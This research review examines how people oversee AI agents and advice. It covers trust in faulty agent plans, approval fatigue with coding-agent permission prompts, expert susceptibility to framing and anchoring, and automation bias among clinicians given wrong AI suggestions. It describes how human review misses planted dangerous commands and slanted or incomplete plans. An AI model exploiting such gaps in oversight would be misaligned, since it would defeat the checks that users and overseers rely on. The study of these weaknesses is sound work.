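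Small error rates also add up. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, about 40% of plans contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A reader who goes by her general impression will probably approve many of these, because most of their steps are sound. Checking each step for two minutes would take 20 minutes, while approving the plan takes a second. Checking steps one at a time could also miss a conflict between them, such as physiotherapy booked for a day when the patient is still in hospital. The plan also works partly as a default, since the reader has to do extra work to get anything else.

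Readers may also lack a fixed standard to check against. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. The obstacles they list to checking its work include the assumptions built into that work and people's changing ideas of what counts as a correct result.

### Six everyday tasks

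*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most direct test. It gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights. GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action. Participants were randomly split into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan, another could correct each action as the model carried it out, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Participants earned a bonus of 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result.

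The researchers rated three of the original plans as sound and three as faulty:

- The currency plan put two transactions under one main step, so the agent would make only the first.
- The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits.
- The repair plan ended with an unnecessary step that matched none of the agent's available actions. In the researchers' example run, the agent requested the same repair twice.

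The table's trust column combines the two groups that couldn't edit the plan. The other columns show how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task and rating of the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct, no control | Correct, edited plan | Correct, checked actions | Correct, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency, faulty | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card, faulty | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
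| TV repair, faulty | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms, sound | 95% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights, sound | 86% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan, sound | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the plans the researchers judged faulty and 87% of those judged sound.

Letting people edit the plans didn't solve this. In the currency task, where the unedited plan always failed, only 10% to 13% of people who could edit it got a correct result. People also made good plans worse. The three sound plans were each rated 5 out of 5 before editing and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards. For the alarms, editing significantly reduced the share of correct results. Across all six tasks, the average rating fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7.

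Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so laziness doesn't explain these results well. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times, and splitting a step was the repair the currency plan needed. One participant, though, admitted finding the planning hard and mostly keeping the original plans because they looked fine.

Some of the faults were also hard for an ordinary reader to recognise. The currency plan had the agent buy euros and then sell dollars, as the user had asked. It was faulty only because it broke the rule of one action per main step, which participants had learned in a short tutorial. A patient might similarly approve a plan that makes medical sense but that the hospital's booking system can't carry out.

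The ratings don't always match the results, either. He and colleagues rated the credit card plan as faulty, but it led to a correct result 78% of the time with no human involvement. They rated the trip plan as sound, but it led to a correct result only 6% of the time, because the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. They measured trust by asking people whether carrying out the plan would produce a correct outcome. People who trusted the credit card plan were therefore mostly right about the outcome but counted as wrong, while those who trusted the trip plan were mostly wrong about the outcome but counted as right. The currency task is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust, because the plan never worked without editing and 84% of people trusted it.

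Even a perfect check of the trip plan would have missed the fault, because it appeared only when the agent picked an itinerary. People who could correct each action got the right result more often (22% to 23%, against 3% to 6%), but more than three-quarters still failed. Watching an agent work is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly.

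Having control over plans or actions made people less confident but didn't make their trust more accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the plans looked trustworthy even when they were wrong because they were clearly structured and covered most of the task. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the wording or layout. Measuring the effect of presentation would require showing people the same faulty plan in a polished version and a rough one.

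### Asking for a revision

A reader who doubts a plan can ask the adviser to revise it, which may make her trust the plan more even if the revision is no better. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explored this in a pilot study with 30 participants. The plans told a robot how to move balls between rooms, and a correct plan reached the goal without breaking any rules. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a conventional search program that was always correct. The other three used GPT-4o and were right half the time. One of these was a basic version, one added explanations and one allowed revisions. To revise a plan, participants chose one of two steps, and the model rewrote the plan from there.

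| Planner | Plans judged correctly | Trust afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 76% | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o, with revision | 69% | 4.45 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. With only two plans per planner, the study could easily miss a real effect or show a false one, so the result is mainly a reason to run a larger experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a planner corrects itself when it revises, and so check the new plan less carefully.

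Participants also rated their trust in the two planners at different points. They rated the basic planner after learning whether its plan was right, and half the time it was wrong. They rated the revisable planner after seeing the new plan. Learning that the basic planner's plan was wrong could therefore explain some of the gap. Within the revision condition, trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45.

Explanations significantly raised the share of correct judgements, to 88%, without clearly changing trust. But each explanation stated whether the plan was correct, and participants read it before judging, so anyone who believed it every time would have scored 100%. The result shows that people use a correct verdict when they get one, which is little help when the adviser has not detected that its plan is wrong.

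Participants judged 76% of the basic planner's plans correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This result is much better than those in the everyday tasks, perhaps because the page showed everything participants needed to check the robot's moves. Someone reading a treatment plan usually has to rely on facts she can't see, such as how old a heart test is.

### Proposing a plan or extending the reader's own

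People who write their own plan before seeing advice can compare the advice with it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two investment assistants built on GPT-4o. RecommendAI proposed funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked people to write down their plan and their reasons, then inserted comments into that text, mostly without naming specific funds to buy.

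The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Each used both assistants, in random order.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Final trades that the AI had proposed | 45% | Not applicable |
| Final trades that were not in the person's own plan | Not applicable | 23% |
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
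| Average number of funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Average increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the results | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |

The figures of 45% and 23% don't show that people relied on RecommendAI twice as much. People would probably have made some of the proposed trades anyway, and one participant had already thought of most of them. Some people using ExtendAI may have changed their plan for reasons unrelated to its comments.

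ExtendAI's advantage in outcomes was small and uncertain. It led to slightly better diversification across countries, but RecommendAI did slightly better across industries. The results varied widely between people, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests because the study was exploratory. The satisfaction ratings depend on fund prices that the researchers invented.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a short paper on the same study, reports that people seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions with ExtendAI and tended to blame RecommendAI for bad results. This is mostly an interpretation of the satisfaction ratings. Reicherts and colleagues also asked people directly how much of the decision was their own and how much was the AI's, but they don't report a difference in the answers.

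Neither assistant's advice contained a planted fault, so the study can't show which approach helps people catch errors. But people tended to judge RecommendAI's proposals one at a time, with less attention to the portfolio as a whole, which might lead them to miss some errors. Two funds can each look sensible but hold many of the same shares, and sensible-looking steps in a treatment plan can conflict.

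Writing a plan first has a drawback besides the extra time. Some people who had already settled on a strategy looked for comments that confirmed it and dismissed the rest. Of the two assistants, 11 people preferred RecommendAI and 10 preferred ExtendAI.

### How often people approve an agent's plans

Most figures from real use come from programming, where agents ask permission before they run commands or start on a plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

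A high approval rate can't show by itself that people are careless. Suppose 3% of requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve all the harmless ones and reject all the harmful ones, for an approval rate of 97%. Someone who rejected 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only 3% of the harmful ones. In general,

approval rate = (1 − *f*) · *a* + *f* · (1 − *c*)

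where *f* is the share of requests that are faulty, *a* is the share of good requests that the person approves, and *c* is the share of faulty ones that she catches. The approval rate alone can't determine *c*. In the everyday tasks, the trust figures were informative only because the researchers had rated the plans separately. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are probably routine.

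To measure *c*, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this problem approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation requests and stop examining them. It notes that Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a central weakness.

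The experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, but it may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command could not have harmed their own work. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have paid some attention to what they approved. If they rejected ordinary requests as rarely as real users do, about 3% of the time, they were several times more likely to reject the dangerous one.

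The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine plans more closely than single commands. People see a plan before the work starts, while permission requests interrupt the work, sometimes dozens of times a day. But a programmer may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind or prefers another method, and she may approve a faulty one. No published figures show how many of the rejected plans, or of the approved ones, were faulty.

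Many people don't review every step. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Several interviewees in the same study said they skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too long to read. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users may have become complacent, or they may have learned which tasks the agent does well.

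Approving only at the end can also waste time, because an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to complete a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. For the surgery plan, this would mean confirming the heart test before anyone books the operating theatre.

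## Are experts less affected by presentation than other readers?

Organisations often have an expert check advice before anyone acts on it. The expert can reduce the effect of a slanted text if the wording sways her less than it sways other readers, or if she looks up facts the text leaves out. Psychologists have studied whether wording sways experts less for more than 40 years, mostly by giving experts and other people the same material in studies that did not involve AI.

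### Doctors

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 outpatients to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Of every 100 people who had surgery, 10 died during treatment and 66 had died within five years. With radiation, none died during treatment and 78 had died within five years. Some participants were given the number who died, and others the number who survived. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when they were given the number who survived.

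*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that, averaged over all participants, 75% chose surgery under the survival wording and 58% under the mortality wording, a shift of 17 percentage points. A teaching exercise called *Puzzle* gives 84% and 50% for the physicians alone, a shift of 34 points, but its figures need some caution because it wrongly describes all the physicians as surgeons. The experiment also varied whether the treatments were named and whether people saw life expectancies. The two sets of figures may not cover the same versions, so they don't show that physicians were more sensitive to the wording than everyone else.

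Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 50 medical students, 50 statistics students and 50 students of other subjects. The shift was much larger this time, with 81% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 20% under the mortality wording. If each group split evenly between the wordings, only one set of percentages fits the published totals and test statistics:

| Students | Chose surgery, survival wording | Chose surgery, mortality wording | Shift |
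|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 72% | 20% | 52 points |
| Statistics | 96% | 24% | 72 points |
| Other subjects | 76% | 16% | 60 points |

With 25 people in each cell, the differences between the groups could easily be chance.

Many participants misread the mortality figures. The text said that of 100 surgery patients, 10 would die during treatment, 32 would have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each number includes the one before, but some people added them up and got 108 deaths. When Macchi and Zulato gave the later deaths as "22 more" and "34 more", the effect of wording disappeared. Part of the apparent difference in how people value lives and deaths may therefore be an arithmetic mistake, which a reviewer could catch by checking the totals.

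A larger Swiss postal survey compared 1,431 doctors with 1,121 people who had recently been in hospital. Both groups read about an invented trial of a new drug that improved survival from 94% to 96% but had more side effects. Each person read either one of three descriptions of the benefit or all three together, assigned at random.

| Description of the benefit | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
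|---|---|---|
| 96% survive instead of 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die instead of 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths fall by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

None of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant. Compared with doctors who saw all three descriptions, those who saw only the survival figures were 18 percentage points less likely to call the drug more effective, and those who saw only the relative reduction were 24 points more likely. But the question was about effectiveness, and a doctor who thinks a drug is more effective may still not prescribe it because of the side effects.

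### Officials and politicians

Civil servants and politicians regularly make decisions for other people, often from plans that someone else has written. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, whose decisions were also affected by whether outcomes were described as gains or losses.

In a follow-up described by the World Bank, a small group of the British staff answered the questions alone and then again in pairs, after a short discussion. Discussion removed the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent on it. It also made people more accurate on a test of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. It made no real difference to the framing effect. The World Bank's explanation is that the framing question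 has no right answer. A colleague can point out that spent money is gone, but neither person can show that choosing the gamble or the certain option is a mistake. If that is correct, a second opinion will help most when a slanted text leads to an error that someone can check.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel a set of decision tasks and found them at least as prone as other citizens to common inconsistencies in choice. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* reports that a framing problem had a larger effect on Canadian members of parliament than on a comparison group of 515 Canadian citizens.

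Neither group of professionals had special knowledge of these problems, so the results mainly show that having a responsible job does not make someone resistant to the effects of wording. In a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues, intelligence analysts also showed a framing effect on the disease problem, and it was larger than the effect among students. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing found no significant difference between types of participant.

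### Philosophers who know the puzzle

Philosophers are a harder test because many of them teach the problems used in the experiments. For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants answered versions of the disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear accident. In the disease problem, 800 people were expected to die, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone.

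On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when they described lives saved, a shift of 47 points. For the other academics the figures were 83% and 43%, a shift of 40 points. The difference between the two shifts was not statistically significant.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told a random half of the participants to think carefully, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing the case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and they typically spent 77 seconds on the first of these problems, compared with 45 for the other half. Wording affected them just as much. They may not have rewritten "200 saved" as "600 die", however, so the result doesn't show whether reflection that includes this step would help.

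The study also found no clearly smaller effect among the 62% of philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects, or among the 13% who claimed expertise in them. Only about 65 people claimed expertise, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Everyone then answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and their choices moved towards those made under the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against Mandel's explanation that people read "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved". The second problem used the same phrases, so that reading should have produced the same framing effect again.

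The same study tested order with the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the "switch" case, a person diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one man, and in the "push" case, a person pushes a man into its path. Of all participants who read the switch case first, 24% judged the two acts equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who read the push case first. There was weak evidence that order affected philosophers less than other academics, and philosophy professors who specialised in ethics appeared to be more affected than other philosophers, but both differences could have been due to chance.

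An earlier experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), also found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. More worryingly, it suggested that the order of the cases changed the general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than doing so as a side effect. In the 2015 study the figures were 62% and 59%, so order may have no reliable effect on philosophers' principles.

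### Judges and random numbers

In the experiments on doctors and philosophers, readers could reasonably treat the wording as a clue to what the writer thought. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) removed that possibility in a study of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered.

In experiments described in *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, along with a statement that the number was random. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

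Because some participants might not have believed the statement, the researchers had junior lawyers produce the demand themselves by rolling dice loaded to give a three or a nine. Although 79% of the lawyers called the number irrelevant to their decision, it influenced their sentences. In another experiment, the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report that judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer when he asked for 34 months than when he asked for 12. That increase is more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

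These experiments show that anchors influence judges, but they had no comparison group of ordinary people, so they don't show whether judges resist anchors better than others do. Within the legal profession, experienced judges were just as biased as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their sentences. If other experts are similar, a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a number in the text has not influenced her. *What have I just done?* cites anchoring among estate agents and doctors working in their own fields, and an experiment in which people who knew more about German cars were no less influenced by anchors when estimating prices.

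An adviser that proposes a specific number, such as a dose or a length of hospital stay, could affect a reviewer in the same way. Unlike the dice roll, the adviser's number would usually carry some information, so moving towards it would often be sensible.

### When expertise helps

Most of these experts knew a lot about their field but had little practice at the judgement the experiment tested. A surgeon may know lung cancer very well but rarely choose between two sets of survival figures and then find out whether the wording misled her. A judge can't find out whether she chose the correct sentence for a crime, because no single sentence is correct. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that people develop reliable intuitions only when their environment has stable patterns and they get enough practice and feedback to learn them.

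Traders of sports memorabilia come closer to meeting these conditions. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List gave people one of two objects of similar value and let them swap it for the other. Inexperienced collectors usually kept what they were given, while professional dealers swapped far more often, as people would if the starting object didn't matter. A further test suggested that much of the difference came from experience itself, and not just from the kind of person who becomes a dealer. The starting object resembles a default, which can also set a reference point. Dealers make this kind of exchange constantly and lose money when they overvalue what they own, whereas few doctors get such quick feedback on a treatment plan.

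Knowledge of the field may help readers more against omission than against framing. In the fault-tree experiment, mechanics allowed for the missing causes better than other people did, though still too little. A surgeon who has treated patients with nerve damage is likely to notice when a plan leaves it out, but her knowledge doesn't change the impression that "90 of 100 survive" makes. However, this comparison is based on very different experiments.

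*Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* tested medical students and junior doctors in Argentina before and after lessons in probability and sampling. Several framing effects became smaller in one group or the other after the lessons. Attribute framing, as in "90% survive", was among the hardest to remove. Participants answered the same questionnaire both times, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again.

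A strong opinion can also make wording irrelevant. In the dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine*, wording affected which treatment physicians chose for patients with haemophilia, but not for patients who injected drugs. The physicians may have had firmer views about the second group. Being unaffected by framing is not necessarily an improvement, because it can result from prejudice just as well as from knowledge.

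Philosophers still dispute how far these results apply to their own work. Egler argues that experiments support the view that training protects philosophers' intuitions about at least one concept from bias. This could be true alongside the results on the disease problem if protection depends on practice with a particular type of case.

Higher stakes may also weaken the effect of framing. The review *Describing treatment effects to patients* found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when its results were presented in terms of survival rather than mortality. The effect was still present, but less convincing, in studies that were well designed or looked at actual decisions. There is less evidence about doctors. Twelve early articles reported randomised trials of framing, but the trials measured only opinions or intended practice and had many methodological faults.

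Presentation also affects professionals' real decisions, though they sometimes resist it. Doctors accepted the default for generic drugs, but when the default number of opioid tablets changed, the number they prescribed changed much less. Economists favoured the first paper on their weekly list. Professionals therefore seem to resist presentation most when they already have a view about the choice, and less when the options look equivalent or they are skimming.

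### Expert and lay shifts compared

The table covers the studies that give percentages for both experts and a comparison group. The shifts are calculated from those percentages. The ratio is the experts' shift divided by the comparison group's, so a value below 1 means the experts were less affected. The last column is the experts' shift minus the comparison group's, with a rough 95% interval that assumes equal numbers of people saw each version.

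| Experts and comparison group | Change in presentation | Expert shift | Comparison shift | Ratio (arithmetic) | Difference in points (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers and other academics | Deaths or lives saved | 47 points | 40 points | 1.18 | +7 (−3 to +17) |
| Doctors and patients | Mortality or survival | 16.5 points | 15.1 points | 1.09 | +1 (−9 to +12) |
| Doctors and patients | Relative reduction or mortality | 25.5 points | 22.5 points | 1.13 | +3 (−6 to +12) |
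| Medical students and other students | Survival or mortality | 52 points | 60 points | 0.87 | −8 (−40 to +24) |
| Statistics students and other students | Survival or mortality | 72 points | 60 points | 1.20 | +12 (−17 to +41) |

The philosophers' result makes a large protective effect unlikely, since the interval puts their shift at most about 3 points below the other academics'. The medical results are less conclusive, because the doctors' shift between mortality and survival wording could be 9 points smaller than the patients', a reduction of more than half. The student groups are too small to rule out either strong protection or a much larger shift.

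None of these experts had a patient's notes or a trial report to check the text against, but an expert who reviews an AI's plan may have both.

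## How much of the shift is left after an expert reviews the AI's advice?

None of the trials below directly measured how much of the shift remains after expert review, because none tested slanted versions of correct advice both with and without that review. Most gave professionals wrong advice and counted how often they followed it, so they provide only indirect evidence about slanted advice.

If a senior doctor signs the clinic's surgery plan without checking it, she passes on any errors and any slant in how it presents the facts. Checking the plan against the patient's notes will reveal a wrong date for a heart test, but not the slant in "90 of 100 patients survive", because that statement is true.

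Let *a* be the share of plans she accepts without checking, and *d* the chance that a check removes a fault's influence on her decision. The share of faults that get through is

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose an expert accepts 40% of the AI's plans unchecked, and her checks on the rest remove 80% of errors but only 30% of slants. Then 52% of errors and 82% of slants get through. A trial that gave her wrong advice would measure the 52%. From that result we could infer that she accepts at most 52% of plans unchecked, but not how well her checks work against slants.

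A slant in an AI's plan may be no more likely than an error to survive expert review. If a senior doctor reads the notes and makes up her mind before she opens the plan, its wording may hardly affect her, whether or not she notices the slant. A slant also influences her less than a wrong answer does. A plan that names the wrong treatment contradicts her directly, while a favourable description only makes one option more attractive, and a firm opinion can outweigh that.

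### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings on breast scans. Suggestions presented as an AI's were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

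| Experience | Readers | Correct, right suggestion | Correct, wrong suggestion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Accuracy fell about 61% as much among the very experienced readers as among the inexperienced ones. A rough 95% interval based on the published spreads is 43% to 80%, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because the very experienced group had only five readers. Moderate experience gave almost no protection, as that group's fall was 94% of the inexperienced group's. The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

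The 61% is only a proxy for the share of the shift that survives expert review, because the suggestions differed in content and the experts were making decisions rather than reviewing. If a reviewer sees the AI's advice alongside the decision of a junior colleague who has already followed it, she sees two opinions that seem to agree, although the colleague's is copied from the AI's.

Nobody read the scans without the AI, so the fall in accuracy combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Suppose that, unaided, the beginners would have graded 50% of scans correctly and the experts 75%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered the beginners' accuracy by 30.2 points and the experts' by 29.5. The experts' total fall would be smaller almost entirely because right suggestions helped them less.

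*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying its figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The AI's error rate in the main set was also high, at 30%. These frequent errors gave readers some chance to grow suspicious, which they would not have with a product that rarely fails.

A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readers' judgments with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

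The very experienced readers' measured shift from these false alarms was zero, but each group's percentages are based on 30 readings, so a rough interval for that shift runs from about 24 points below zero to 24 points above. The upper end would be 60% of the beginners' 40-point shift, so the result is compatible with the one from the mammogram experiment.

Computer advice can also hurt skilled readers more than weaker ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites work by Povyakalo and colleagues on computer aids for reading mammograms. The aids raised sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader finds, by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. When the aid fails to mark a cancer, a strong reader can dismiss a finding she would otherwise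 have reported, while a weak reader is affected less because she misses many cancers anyway.

In these imaging studies, the closest equivalent to an omission is an AI that fails to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly flagged nothing. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the missing flag seems to have changed where they looked as well as how they judged what they saw. If a surgery plan doesn't mention nerve damage, a reviewer may likewise not think to look it up. If she has only the plan, she also has less information to check than the radiologists, who had the whole image.

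### Doctors with wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse whether it was labelled as human or AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI advice, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

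The label changes only how the advice is presented. In Gaube and colleagues' study, it altered radiologists' opinions of the advice, but inaccurate advice still did harm. This is a reason not to rely on an expert's statement that she is sceptical of AI.

Jabbour and colleagues tested advice with a consistent bias in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw explanations with the AI's predictions, and the rest saw only the predictions.

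Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points to 61.7%, which puts their accuracy without the AI at about 73%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy was 63.9% when the biased AI's predictions came with explanations, an improvement that was not statistically significant. The explanations did not reliably help clinicians notice when the model relied on the wrong thing, though in principle they should.

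This trial also measured clinicians' accuracy without the AI, so its results show whether the AI helped or harmed. Among clinicians who saw explanations, the ordinary AI raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased one lowered it by about 9. The trial included no non-experts for comparison, so there is no ratio like the 61% for radiologists.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations had no errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations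 for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but within a trained doctor's ability to spot.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

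These averages understate the errors' effect, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If the errors did not affect performance on those cases, the unadjusted fall in correct diagnoses was about 29 points in the faulty cases. Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. If the others were unaffected, the fall in the faulty cases was about 41 points among those who consulted it. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

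In most of these trials, the AI advises a professional, who makes the decision. When a doctor instead edits text written by an AI, any error stays in unless she removes it. Biro and colleagues simulated this in 2025 by having 20 primary care doctors edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that most of them missed significant errors.

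This appears to be the study that Fox and colleagues cite, in which doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements. If so, it is the most relevant of these trials to a plan that leaves out a risk. Between 65% and 75% of doctors would have sent the patient a message without correcting the fault. But the simulation stopped at the doctor, so it doesn't show what patients would have done after reading the message.

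### Do citations make doctors accept an answer?

Citations are supposed to help a reader check advice, but they can also make it look better supported than it is. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how they relate to doctors' decisions. In their experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries answered 16 written questions each about skin disease. For every question, the physician went through the same steps:

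1. She chose an answer without help.
2. She saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and judged whether each passage supported that answer.
3. She kept her own answer or changed it.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's advice. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without the AI, so some of these changes may have come from a second look at the questions. With the AI's help, physicians were no more accurate than the AI alone.

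The table shows the cases in which the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: kept her own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when they judged that no passage supported it, but when they thought at least one did, they gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. They judged that at least one passage supported the wrong answer in 23 of 48 cases, even though no genuine source could have established it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many of these passages dealt with the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

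The citations were not randomised. Every AI answer came with at least one, and the physicians decided which were supportive after seeing the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that citations caused physicians to accept the AI's answer. A physician who already doubts her own answer may be more likely both to judge the citations supportive and to switch.

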